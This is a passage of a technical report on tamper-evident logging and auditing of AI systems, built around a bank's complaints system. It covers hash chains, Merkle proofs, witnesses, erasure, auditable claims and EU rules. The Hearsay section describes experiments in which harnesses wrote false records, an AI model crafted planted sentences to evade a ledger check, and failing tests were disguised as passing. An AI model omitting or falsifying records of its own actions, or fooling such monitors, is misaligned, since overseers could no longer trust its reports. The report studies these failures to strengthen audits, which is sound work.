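Suppose that the complaints system recommended $300 for complaint 8813, staff refused to pay, and a manager later changes the entry to hide the recommendation. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters:

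| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Text after the edit | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complaint 8812: recommend $0 | 7c1e | Unchanged | 7c1e |
| 2 | Complaint 8813: recommend $300 | b90a | Complaint 8813: recommend $0 | 41f7 |
| 3 | Complaint 8814: recommend $45 | 2d63 | Unchanged | e85c |

If the manager changes only the text, a checker who recomputes the second hash gets 41f7 instead of b90a. If the manager also replaces b90a with 41f7, the third hash no longer matches, because the bank calculated 2d63 from b90a. But if the manager then replaces 2d63 with e85c, the chain is consistent again, and a checker with only this copy will find nothing wrong.

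Rewriting a chain takes very little time. *AuditWeave* (2026), a logging tool for AI-assisted work, can add about 44,600 hash-chained events a second on a single processor core, so the manager could rebuild a year's log of 60,000 complaints in under two seconds. *AIAUTHZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes aiAuthZ, a gateway that decides whether an AI agent may carry out an action and records each decision in the same kind of chain. Its checking tool distinguishes missing numbers, wrong predecessors and altered rows, but Kodathala acknowledges that it cannot detect a rewrite of the entire database unless someone has stored the latest hash elsewhere.

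The chain also depends on every program converting the same entry into exactly the same bytes. If one program writes an amount as "300" and another writes it as "300.0", the hashes will differ even though the entry hasn't changed. Conversely, joining fields without marking where each one ends can give different entries the same hash. Entry number 1 with the text "2 claims" and entry number 12 with the text " claims" could both become "12 claims". Designers prevent both problems by fixing the order, format and boundaries of every field.

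### Checkpoints

A complete rewrite can be detected only if someone else holds a checkpoint, which usually contains the number of entries, the latest hash, the time and the operator's signature. If the regulator received a checkpoint with the hash 2d63 on the night of the third entry, the manager's rebuilt chain would not match it. Without the signature, the bank could accuse the regulator of inventing the checkpoint.

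A checkpoint protects only the entries that precede it. The complaints system handles about 164 complaints a day, so with a daily checkpoint the bank could secretly rewrite up to a day's worth of entries. An hourly checkpoint would reduce this to about seven entries.

Schneier and Kelsey make it harder for intruders to alter a log undetected by giving each entry an authentication code that the machine computes with a secret key. After writing the entry, the machine replaces the key with a hash of that key and destroys the old one. The hash cannot feasibly be reversed, so an intruder who steals the current key cannot work out earlier keys or forge codes for earlier entries. A trusted second machine knows the first key and can recompute all the others. The intruder can still delete entries, but the trusted machine will detect this the next time the two machines communicate.

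This works well against someone who breaks in on Tuesday and tries to change Monday's log. It offers little protection against a bank that planned to cheat from the start, because it could have kept a copy of the first key. Crosby and Wallach designed their log for that harder case, which is also the one that matters to an outside reviewer.

### Merkle trees

A hash chain is inefficient for an outsider who wants to check a single entry. To confirm that complaint 8813 belongs to a chain with a given final hash, the customer would have to work through every later entry. Crosby and Wallach estimate that for a log of 80 million events, checking a randomly chosen event this way could require an 800-megabyte file. Their tree-based design needs about 3 kilobytes.

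They build on the Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. With four entries whose hashes are a_1 to a_4, the calculation is:

n_12 = H(a_1 || a_2)

n_34 = H(a_3 || a_4)

root = H(n_12 || n_34)

The root takes the place of the latest hash in the checkpoint. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. For the third entry, the operator supplies the entry's text and the hashes a_4 and n_12. The customer hashes the text to get a_3, combines a_3 with a_4 to get n_34, combines n_34 with n_12, and checks that the result matches the root in the checkpoint. The customer sees only hashes of the other complaints.

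Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. A log of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports proofs of 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, for a log of 10,000 agent actions. Zhang's system, PunkGo, puts a zero byte before each entry when hashing it, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes from inside the tree as an entry.

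A consistency proof shows that a newer log extends an older one. Suppose the regulator holds a checkpoint from when the log had three entries. The old root was H(n_12 || a_3), because the third entry had no partner yet. The operator supplies n_12, a_3 and a_4. The regulator rebuilds the old root from n_12 and a_3, and the new root from all three values. If the manager had edited the second entry after that checkpoint, the new tree would contain a different n_12, and no single value of n_12 could produce both roots.

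Neither proof shows that the operator has handed over every relevant entry. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) gives the example of a log that holds twenty records matching a request and returns ten of them, all with valid proofs. A reviewer can avoid this by downloading the entire log and searching it independently. Zhao points out that even an intact and fully disclosed log cannot show events that nobody recorded.

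### Showing different logs to different people

A dishonest operator can deceive people without editing a log by keeping two conflicting logs from the start, which security researchers call a split view. The bank might show the regulator a log in which the system recommended $300 for complaint 8813, and show the customer's lawyer one in which it recommended nothing. Each log would have valid signatures, inclusion proofs and consistency proofs.

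If the bank has given the regulator and the lawyer different versions of the log, they can expose this by comparing checkpoints. If both checkpoints cover 50,000 entries but have different roots, the bank's own signatures prove that it kept two versions. If one covers 50,000 entries and the other 52,000, they can ask the bank for a consistency proof, which it won't be able to produce.

Getting people to compare checkpoints is difficult. Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020), most of them at Google, observed that most proposed systems relied on gossip, in which users pass checkpoints to one another, but that existing gossip protocols were not suited to near-term deployment. A bank's customers don't know each other and have little reason to exchange hashes.

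The bank can instead appoint outside organisations, called witnesses, to compare checkpoints for all readers. Each witness keeps the last checkpoint it signed and signs a new one only after receiving a consistency proof that connects the two. Readers reject any checkpoint that lacks enough witness signatures.

The number of signatures required determines how many witnesses would have to cheat. With five witnesses and a threshold of three, two conflicting checkpoints would need six signatures between them, so at least one witness must have signed both. With N witnesses and a threshold of k, at least

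2k − N

witnesses must have signed both. Raising the threshold to four would mean that three of the five had to cheat, although two unavailable witnesses would then be enough to block new checkpoints. A threshold of two would be useless against a split view, because the bank could show one log to two honest witnesses and another log to two others.

### Certificate Transparency as a precedent

Certificate Transparency applies these ideas across the web. Websites prove their identity to browsers with certificates, and hundreds of certificate authorities together issue tens of millions of these a day. A dishonest or careless authority could issue a certificate for a bank's website to a criminal, who could then impersonate the bank.

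Certificate Transparency requires certificate authorities to submit certificates to public logs built as Merkle trees. The log's operator returns a signed promise to add the certificate, typically within 24 hours, and major browsers reject certificates without at least two such promises from different logs. Organisations called monitors download the logs, check that no entries have been removed, and alert website owners to certificates they never requested. An authority can still issue a bad certificate, but the logs preserve evidence of it. They showed that Symantec, then a certificate authority, had issued several unauthorised certificates.

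*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) uses automated proof software to determine whom users must still trust. The basic system reliably identifies a dishonest certificate authority only if the log's operator is honest. A dishonest operator could promise to add a certificate and never do so, and none of the browsers Treitz examined requests proof that the certificate was included. Requesting this proof would take time and reveal to the operator which sites the user visits.

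As a partial solution, some Chrome users' browsers send Google a random sample of certificates and promises, and Google checks whether they appear in the logs. If each use of a bad certificate against a participating user has a 1% chance of being sampled, an attacker who targets five such users has about a 5% chance of being caught, while one who targets 500 has a 99% chance. Sampling is therefore much better at catching mass attacks than attacks on a single activist or executive.

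Treitz proves that if Google's monitor is honest, users don't need to trust the log for any certificate that this kind of auditing covers. Exchanging checkpoints achieves less. It can expose a log that shows different views, but it can't identify which authority issued a bad certificate, because a checkpoint doesn't contain the certificate. For most connections, users still depend on a pool of seven or eight approved logs. Treitz knows of no browser that has adopted the newer standard, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*.

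The bank can use the same trees and witnesses as certificate logs, but its log would not get the same public scrutiny because complaints are private. Certificates are public, and website owners have a strong reason to look for false ones. Witnesses who see only the bank's checkpoints could catch it rewriting an entry but couldn't judge whether the entry was accurate. Customers could do some of this checking if each decision letter included the customer's log entry, an inclusion proof and a signed checkpoint. A customer who kept the letter could later prove what the bank had recorded at the time, and the bank would not know which customers had thrown theirs away.

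### Where to keep checkpoints

Placing a checkpoint outside the operator's control is called anchoring. There are four common places to do it:

| Place | Whom or what readers must trust | What it contributes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamping service | The service's clock and signing key | A signed statement that the checkpoint existed by a certain time | It will stamp two conflicting checkpoints without comparing them |
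| Transparency log with witnesses | Enough of the witnesses | A shared record, and a check that each checkpoint extends the last | The parties have to agree on the log and witnesses beforehand |
| Write-once storage | The storage provider | Preservation of the checkpoint, and of the log itself, until a set date | The bank may control the account and choose which files to show |
| Blockchain | The network's continued operation and resistance to rewriting | One public sequence of checkpoints that survives the bank's closure | It accepts a false log as readily as a true one, and nobody can withdraw what it holds |

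A timestamping service is the simplest choice, and needs to see only the hash. But a bank that kept two logs could have both stamped every night and later produce whichever one suited it. To prevent this, the bank would have to send every checkpoint to someone who notices when two conflict.

As Brömme explains, an anchor shows that the data existed no later than the moment of anchoring. If a bank invented its March log in September and anchored it then, it could prove only that the log existed in September. A reviewer should therefore check that the bank anchored its log on schedule throughout the period under review, and treat any gap as a stretch of log that the bank could have rewritten.

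Only storage protects against the loss of the log. If a fire destroys the bank's servers, a checkpoint held by the regulator proves that a log once existed but can't restore its entries. The bank needs a second copy somewhere its administrators can't delete it.

### What the protection costs

In 2026, researchers published measurements of several systems for logging AI agents. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines a hash chain, Merkle trees of 100 events each, and anchoring on a blockchain. In Figuera's system, Sello, the service that an agent calls signs an encrypted receipt and publishes it in a log with witnesses.

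| System | What the designers timed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder (Bindschaedler and colleagues) | Recording one event | 0.048 milliseconds, against 0.020 for a plain log |
| *AuditWeave* | Recording one event in a hash chain | About 0.022 milliseconds |
| aiAuthZ (Kodathala) | Deciding on an action and recording the decision | 0.006 to 0.030 milliseconds |
| PunkGo (Zhang) | Handling one agent action | Under 1.3 milliseconds |
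| Sello (Figuera) | Creating a receipt; verifying it | 0.45 milliseconds; 0.28 milliseconds |

Readers can't rank the systems by these figures, because the designers used different computers and timed different work. Figuera used a simulated log on the same machine, so the Sello figures leave out the network. *AuditWeave* is 93 times slower than adding items to a list in memory, but the time it adds is small compared with a call to an AI model. In Kodathala's tests, a model call took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds, tens of thousands of times longer than any of the hash-chain measurements.

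The logs also need little storage. Agent Flight Recorder uses 512 bytes per event instead of 272, so 60,000 complaints a year with one event each would need about 31 megabytes. Its slowest step, sealing a batch of 100 events and signing the anchor, takes about 30 milliseconds, and a live system could do this in the background.

To test whether their system would detect tampering, Bindschaedler and colleagues also edited, deleted or reordered events at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The hash chain alone detected every reordering and nine of the ten edits and deletions. It missed changes to the last event because no later event contained its hash. Adding the Merkle trees made those changes detectable, but only anchoring exposed a second, competing version of the log. Unlike the bank's manager in the example above, the simulated attackers did not recompute the later hashes, so the chain's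 90% detection rate is little guide to how well it would detect tampering by an operator who knows how the log works.

### Whether a blockchain adds anything

The price of blockchain anchoring depends mainly on the network. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated it by measuring the computation each anchor needs and applying assumed prices. Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum network but only $2.30 on a layer-2 network, which processes transactions separately and settles them on Ethereum in bulk. At those prices, a bank that anchored one checkpoint a day would pay about $2,500 a year on the main network or 84 cents on layer 2. Anchoring is also fast. *A Blockchain-as-a-Service Solution for TAFES-Compliant Verification of Fair Trade Certifications* (2026), a supply-chain study, found that a layer-2 test network typically took about two seconds to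 include an anchor.

Bindschaedler and colleagues compare five arrangements and conclude that only a blockchain gives strangers a common record without requiring them to agree in advance on whose records to trust. This could matter, for example, when two companies' agents have harmed each other's business and the companies share no regulator or auditor. *Blockchain-Based Auditing of Transparent Log Servers*, by Nguyen, Eisenbarth and colleagues, also proposes a blockchain, because users have no incentive to gossip, meaning to compare the versions of the log they have been shown.

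This advantage is limited because a reader still has to know which blockchain account belongs to the bank's official log. If the bank secretly anchored a second log from another account, both would look valid to someone who didn't know which account was official. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore have each operator publish its account separately, for example in a signed document, so the parties still need an agreed source for that information. The blockchain also stores whatever root the operator submits, whereas a witness can refuse to sign until it has seen a consistency proof.

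*Gyokuro* (2026), a design for looking up records privately, argues that defeating split views always takes an outside party, and lists monitors, gossip and blockchains as alternatives. No 2026 measurement shows that a blockchain does this better than witnesses. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test an alternative, and they accept that a transparency log or timestamping service may be simpler and cheaper where the parties have already agreed on an auditor. The bank is in that position because its regulator, external auditor and customers can all hold checkpoints. A blockchain would be a reasonable backup in case those parties lost their copies, but it would add little to three or four independent witnesses.

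### Erasing personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. A customer might ask the bank to erase a complaint that describes an illness. If the full text is in the hash chain, deleting it will look like tampering, and if it is in write-once storage, the bank can't delete it.

The usual solution is for the bank to encrypt each complaint, store the encrypted text outside the log, and put only a hash in the log. To erase a complaint, the bank destroys the decryption key, which makes every copy of the encrypted text unreadable, including those in backups or write-once storage. The hash stays in the log, so the chain still verifies. Kodathala's aiAuthZ uses a variant that clears the encrypted text and adds an entry recording the erasure. This is simpler, but it leaves copies in old backups.

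Destroying a key does not erase data if the system can recreate the key. Agent Flight Recorder calculates each event's key from a key for the whole batch, so that an auditor can receive the keys to three events in a batch of 100 without being able to read the rest. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that deleting an event's key therefore does not erase the event while the batch key exists. Under their formula, the batch key can also be recalculated from a master secret. A bank that expects erasure requests would do better to generate a separate random key for each customer, so that it can destroy one customer's key without affecting anyone else. It must also destroy every backup of that key.

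Someone may be able to work out the original text from the remaining hash if the text was short and predictable. If it contained only a customer number between one and a million and a whole-dollar amount up to $500, there would be 500 million possibilities, and an ordinary computer could hash them all within minutes and find the match. The bank can prevent this by adding a long random value to the text before hashing it and destroying that value along with the key. It could also build the hash chain from the encrypted text instead of the original, as Schneier and Kelsey do. They chose this so that a checker could verify entries without reading them, but it also makes guessing useless once the key is gone.

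Some entries can be deleted entirely when their retention period ends. Crosby and Wallach's tree lets an operator delete old entries under an agreed rule, such as "delete closed complaints after six years", and prove that it deleted no others.

It is still unclear whether destroying a key satisfies the law. A regulator could decide that encrypted text is still personal data, particularly if someone might break the encryption in future, or that a hash beside a customer number and a date still identifies a person. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that the answer depends on the jurisdiction, how easily the remaining details can be linked to someone, and how long the operator keeps them, and they do not claim that their method is legally sufficient. The bank can reduce the risk by using random reference numbers in the log and by anchoring only Merkle roots, each of which covers many entries.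 It should be most careful with a public blockchain, because it could not remove anything there that a court later ruled was personal data.

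## What a log can and cannot prove

Hash chains, checkpoints and witnesses can show that nobody has changed a log's entries (integrity), but not that the log contains every relevant event (completeness). If the complaints system handled 164 complaints on Tuesday but logged only 160, all 160 entries would still verify. An unaltered entry can also be false. For example, a program might write "approved by staff" each time a payment goes out, whether or not anybody looked at it.

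The draft European standard for AI logs, *AI trustworthiness framework* from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), defines "integrity" more broadly, as "accuracy and completeness". That is much more than a hash chain can establish. A vendor that advertises "log integrity" could mean either this or the narrower property that a hash chain provides. Accountants test separately for completeness and for occurrence, which means that the recorded events happened.

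To test completeness or occurrence, a checker needs another record of the same events, written by a party or component that the audited party does not control. For example, customers' receipts for the complaints they filed on Tuesday could reveal the four missing entries.

### The Post Office Horizon case

British courts convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters, the people who ran Post Office branches, using computer records that turned out to be unreliable. Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu, calculated how much cash each branch should hold. If a branch held less, the Post Office demanded the difference from its sub-postmaster, and it prosecuted many sub-postmasters for theft or false accounting. English courts presumed that a computer had worked properly unless someone produced evidence that it hadn't. Sub-postmasters could rarely do so, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held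 most of the evidence.

In December 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled in *Bates v Post Office* that Horizon had contained bugs that could create false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied. Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions by statute in 2024. In the first volume of its report, published in July 2025, the public inquiry chaired by Wyn Williams concluded that some Post Office employees knew or should have known that the software could make errors.

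A tamper-evident log with outside checkpoints could have exposed remote edits to entries that a checkpoint already covered. It would not have exposed a new transaction that Fujitsu's staff inserted under a branch's name, because that would have looked like an ordinary entry. It would not have exposed the bugs either. In 2015 Horizon recorded a single £8,000 delivery of cash to a small branch four times, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. All four entries could have had valid hashes. To find the error, someone had to compare them with a record of the cash actually sent.

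### What makes a claim auditable

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao adapts the conditions that accountants check before they accept an assurance engagement. A claim about an AI agent is auditable if it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

1. the policy that the agent must follow, including its version
2. the actions and the period that the claim covers
3. the records needed to settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
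4. the rule for reaching a verdict.

"Our agent is safe" fails on all four counts. For a claim that every action met a policy, Zhao's rule allows three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records show a single violation. If the violation is an omission, such as a missing approval, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period, since otherwise the approval might have existed and been lost. The claim is supported only if there is evidence that the records captured every action and that each one complied. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor must name the missing record.

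### The March emails

Zhao describes an invented firm whose AI agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm claims that "a person approves every external email". Zhao rewrites this as a claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of a policy called P-7. Under P-7, each such email needs a grant, a permission issued by the firm's authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email goes out. The new claim can be checked, but it is narrower because it leaves out emails without attachments.

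The auditor can draw on three records: the agent's own log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the log of the mail gateway, which every external email has to pass through. They lead to different findings for four emails:

| Email | What the records contain | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | A person approved the grant at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the email at 10:02:15 with the same recipient and attachment hash | Complied with P-7 |
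| tx-23 | The agent logged a confirmation in its chat window, and the gateway delivered the email, but the server's complete log has no grant | Violated P-7, so the March claim is contradicted |
| tx-31 | The agent's log names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration | Undecidable |
| A fourth email | The gateway delivered it from the agent's account, but the agent's log has no entry and the server has no matching grant | Undecidable |

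A log can pass an integrity check and still be incomplete. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes verification, but it lists three emails with attachments while the gateway lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that its software does not log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. The signature does not help the auditor choose between these explanations. If the gateway also recorded which program sent each email, the auditor could establish whether the agent was responsible.

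Zhao is right that it would be a mistake to call email tx-31 a violation, because someone may have approved it. But this could give a firm that expects a bad result an incentive to lose the log, since "undecidable" looks better than "contradicted". Zhao recommends reporting a lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping. The firm's customers could go further and insist that the policy require the firm to keep every grant for a fixed period, so that losing one is a violation whatever the cause.

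### Why an organisation's own records are not enough

Zhao also proves that records written only by the audited party can never support a claim that every action complied. Suppose the auditor has only the agent's log, which lists emails a and b, and both had valid grants. The claim is true if the agent sent only those two emails, but false if it also sent email c without a grant and left it out of the log.

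Any rule that uses only the log must return the same verdict in both cases, because the log is the same. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent c, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so a rule that is never wrong must return "undecidable". The same argument applies to a log of any length, because the agent could always have committed one more violation without recording it. Signatures and checkpoints of the logged entries don't help, since they would also be identical in both cases. A gateway outside the agent's control would distinguish the two cases, because it would record c.

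Such a claim is much easier to contradict than to support. One authenticated violation is enough to contradict it, even if the auditor doesn't know about every other email.

The proof is valid, but how much it matters in practice depends on how well Zhao's model fits real organisations. In the model, the audited party may omit an action but never records one it did not take. Real software can also record actions it did not take. Allowing for invented entries does not solve the problem with the agent's log, because it only adds possibilities that the auditor cannot tell apart. But it does weaken the case against tx-23, which relies partly on the agent's own entry to show that the agent sent the email rather than a person using its account.

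The model also holds only if the independent records are accurate and outside the audited party's control. In the example, other teams at the same firm run the gateway and the authorization server. Their records are independent enough if the auditor suspects the agent or the engineers who run it, but not if the auditor suspects management, who could order all three teams to change their records. A customer suing the firm would do better with a record from the recipient's mail server.

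Even an accurate gateway records only what passes through it. An agent with access to the web could upload a confidential file to a public site without sending any email, and the claim about emails would remain true. Zhao also assumes that an approval recorded for an account came from its owner, but a colleague might have used the owner's unlocked computer. No log can show whether the person who clicked "approve" understood the document.

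Finally, the proof is about certainty, while auditors usually work with samples and accept some risk of error. Suppose an auditor picks 300 complaints at random from an outside email provider's delivery records and finds all of them in the bank's log. By the rule of three, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the complaints sent that way are missing from the log. This is useful evidence that the log is nearly complete, but it doesn't show that the log contains every complaint, since 1% of 60,000 complaints is 600.

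### Testing a second record

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an independent record adds in practice. It studied coding agents, which run inside a harness, the software that passes messages between the language model and its tools. The harness usually also writes the only record of what happened. None of the 16 harnesses it examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Three had an append-only log, but the harness wrote it, and the other 13 had no such log.

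In their simplest experiment, the researchers added a hash chain to the log of a harness called aider, then made the harness write false records as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had not produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs. A ledger kept outside the harness revealed the false record in every run.

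The hash chain's failure was predictable because the harness hashed whatever it wrote, true or false. The experiment confirms Zhao's argument but adds little to it. The harder question is whether the ledger can find errors that nobody pointed out in advance, without raising false alarms.

The ledger has two parts. One logs every request from the harness to the model and every reply, and the other logs every process that starts and every file that changes. Software then compares the ledger with the harness's record. Anything that appears only in the ledger may have been omitted from the record, and anything that appears only in the record may be fabricated. Each record format needs a short set of rules for splitting it into comparable pieces, plus exemptions for text that the harness legitimately writes itself.

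| Test | False records reported | Clean records wrongly flagged as containing additions or changes |
|---|---|---|
| Harness made to write falsely | 28 of 28 | Not measured |
| New records in five formats | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 with only the exemptions named beforehand |
| Another vendor's model, with all rules fixed before the runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses under the same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

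The 84 clean records are the best evidence on false alarms, because Dai and colleagues could not adjust the rules after seeing them. The records came from only 14 tasks, so they are not fully independent. Even if they were, the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate would be about 3.5%. If the bank compared 164 complaints a day this way, that rate would produce about six false alarms daily, which a small team could probably investigate.

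The ledger also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. When the model sends several tool calls in one reply, a widely used harness called SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts it for a single call, but saves neither the original reply nor the rejection. Records from 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with the third vendor's model lacked tool calls for this or a similar reason, though all 19 looked complete.

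Careful reading is a poor substitute for an immutable log when checking whether records have been altered. Researchers altered 115 records in one place each and tested three AI readers. The one that best distinguished altered records from originals detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. Another detected 85% but wrongly suspected 42% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, detected 37% of the alterations. The researchers had refined the alterations until a strong model could not identify the altered copy with both versions side by side, so readers might detect cruder alterations more often.

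Dai and colleagues then gave an AI model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add false statements that would escape detection. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed. But all 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence from the same record got through, because the software checked only whether the ledger contained that sentence. A stricter version, which lets each ledger entry account for only one sentence, caught all 50 attempts in the next round.

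A harness can also deceive the model. In 14 further runs, the researchers changed the output of any failing software tests to look successful before it reached the model or the ledger. The false result entered the ledger as part of the harness's conversation with the model. But the other part of the ledger had logged the exit code, a number that a program returns to signal success or failure, and this exposed the deception in all 11 runs that had a failing result to change. This suggests that the bank needs a record of effects, such as payments, as well as a copy of the model's conversations.

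The results cover five harnesses and coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and the ledger could check only the exit code of a run's final tool output, not its text. The method also assumes whoever runs the ledger is honest. The researchers partly tested that assumption by retrieving the model vendor's copies of 708 calls, which matched the ledger byte for byte. The bank's vendor could supply the same kind of evidence if it stores the calls, though the bank may have asked it not to, to protect customers' privacy.

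### What to record

Even a complete log is of little use if the entries leave out what a reviewer needs. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes one chronological log for both technical events and the decisions people make about them. Every entry would have a time, an actor, an event type, and fixed identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment involved. The table applies this scheme to the complaints system, with a few additions.

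| Event | What the entry should contain |
|---|---|
| Data | Source, version, licence and approved uses of each dataset |
| Training | Model version, code version, settings and the datasets used |
| Evaluation | Version tested, test cases, results and known limitations |
| Approval | Who approved what, for which use, why, and under which conditions; any waiver and its expiry date |
| Deployment | Start time, prompt, filters, settings, and who can change or withdraw the system |
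| Change | What changed, who authorised it, the reason, and the new evaluation |
| Each recommendation | System version and configuration, complaint text, account data used, and output |
| Each tool call | The tool, its exact arguments, such as the account and the amount, and the result |
| Human intervention | Who reviewed the recommendation, what they saw, what they decided, and when |

The vendor trained the model, so the bank cannot write the log entries on training. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the vendor publish a signed reference to its log, with model versions and hashes but no confidential content. An auditor could then confirm, without reading the vendor's data, that the two companies' records concern the same model.

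A log that omits the arguments of a tool call cannot show exactly what an agent did. Zhao points out that a draft Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard for identifying AI agents includes the requested action among its minimum log fields, but not the action's arguments. An entry such as "sent a payment" would meet that minimum, but a reviewer could not tell whether the agent sent $30 to the right customer or $3,000 to a stranger.

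Ojewale and colleagues also released a small Python library that records such events in a hash chain. They say an auditor can recompute the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log, but a chain missing its last hundred entries still verifies unless someone else holds a later checkpoint. They leave for future research whether auditors reach better conclusions with the library. They also caution that a log shows the order of events but not their causes. If complaints about refusals rise the day after a new prompt goes live, the prompt may be the cause, but the bank would have to rerun old complaints with both prompts to find out.

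### What fuller logs cost

Detailed logs collect sensitive information in one place. Complaints may describe illness, debt or divorce, and a second record gives thieves another copy to steal. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping as little personal content as possible and preferring metadata to raw text. Metadata may not settle a dispute, however. If the bank keeps only the hash of a complaint, it can check whether the customer's copy matches the original, but it cannot recover the text if everyone has lost it. The bank could keep the full text encrypted for as long as customers can challenge a decision. Zhao suggests limiting the second record to the fields that the decision rule needs, which for payments might be a reference number, a time, an account and an amount.

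Logs can also be used to monitor staff. The time between a recommendation and its approval may show that someone approves payments in two seconds without reading them, but a manager could use the same data to punish slow and careful workers. Ojewale and colleagues recommend that access to the log be legitimate, proportionate and recorded.

Storage is rarely the main obstacle for a system of this size. At 100 kilobytes per complaint, a year's records would take about 6 gigabytes. Dai and colleagues found that their ledger needed at least 1.08 times as much space as the records it checked, but it actually used 2.78 times as much because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step. When agents produce millions of entries, finding the few that matter becomes harder than storing them.

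The bank must also decide what happens when logging fails. A draft international standard for AI logs, ISO/IEC 24970, requires a system's documentation to specify how the system handles failures, such as running out of log memory. The complaints system could stop making recommendations until the log works again, because staff can handle complaints without them. Stopping a fraud alarm might do more harm than running it for an hour without a log.

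### Logging under the EU AI Act

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after the system goes on sale, and let the deployer, the organisation using the system, monitor its operation. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

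Article 12 does not require logs to be immutable, nor does it mention hash chains, signatures, write-once storage or checkpoints held by outsiders. A bank could therefore comply with the article by recording every required event in a database that its own administrators can edit, though other laws may require more. The IETF draft does require tamper-evident audit records, but Zhao notes that the draft creates no legal duty.

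Article 19, as adopted in 2024 and reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. Six months can be too short for a dispute. A customer who learns after eight months that a system wrongly rejected a loan application might find the record gone, so the bank should base the retention period on how long such errors take to surface.

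These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July 2026, amended the Act and postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that safety law already regulates. A grace period also covers many systems that are on the market before the deadline, unless their design later changes significantly.

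The list of stand-alone systems includes those that assess people's creditworthiness, so a European bank's loan model would normally have to comply. A system that recommends compensation for complaints probably would not, although it too can wrongly deny people money.

Two standards will fill in some of the detail. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO/IEC 24970 provides the international technical specification, while the European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and connects it to the Act. Neither was final by late September 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 had been at the final-draft voting stage since 28 August. The consultation on prEN 18229-1 ran from 28 May to 27 July, according to the Serbian standards institute's *AI trustworthiness framework* (ISS, 2026), and CEN then listed the standard as under approval.

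Both drafts go further than Article 12 in some respects. An earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970, from November 2025, allows observers outside the system to supply log entries, and says logging can include checks for accuracy, completeness and tampering. It therefore permits an independent record but does not require one. The European draft counts an expected change that fails to happen as an event, so a missed staff review could warrant its own entry. Where harm would be irreversible, it also requires the provider to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and its cause, which could take much longer than six months.

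If the EU's Official Journal cites a finished standard, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the first such citation under the Act came in October and was for a quality management standard. Companies that design their logs before the logging standards are finished will have to work from drafts that may change.

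## Independent checks across the four records

A complete log can show what a system told a customer, but a reviewer needs the other three records to find out whether the organisation had tested and approved that version for that purpose. Ojewale and colleagues describe an imaginary case that requires all four records. A retail bank licenses a language model, trains it further on customer-service transcripts and mortgage policies, and calls the result BankGPT. The assistant explains mortgages, estimates what customers can afford and refers them to staff. Human loan officers decide on the loans. Months later, a customer complains that BankGPT recommended a mortgage that the bank's underwriters had judged unsuitable for the customer's income and risk profile after the recommendation.

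### Tracing one piece of mortgage advice

The table follows this complaint through the bank's records, with invented identifiers, dates and results.

| Record | What the reviewer finds | What leads to the next record |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | BankGPT recommended an interest-only mortgage on 14 May 2026 | Conversation C-88213 |
| Log entry | The question and answer, at 19:42 that day | Deployment D-112 |
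| Deployed version | Model 2.3 with prompt 14, filters and settings; live for 20% of mobile users since 2 May | Configuration hash 9e41; use UC-031 |
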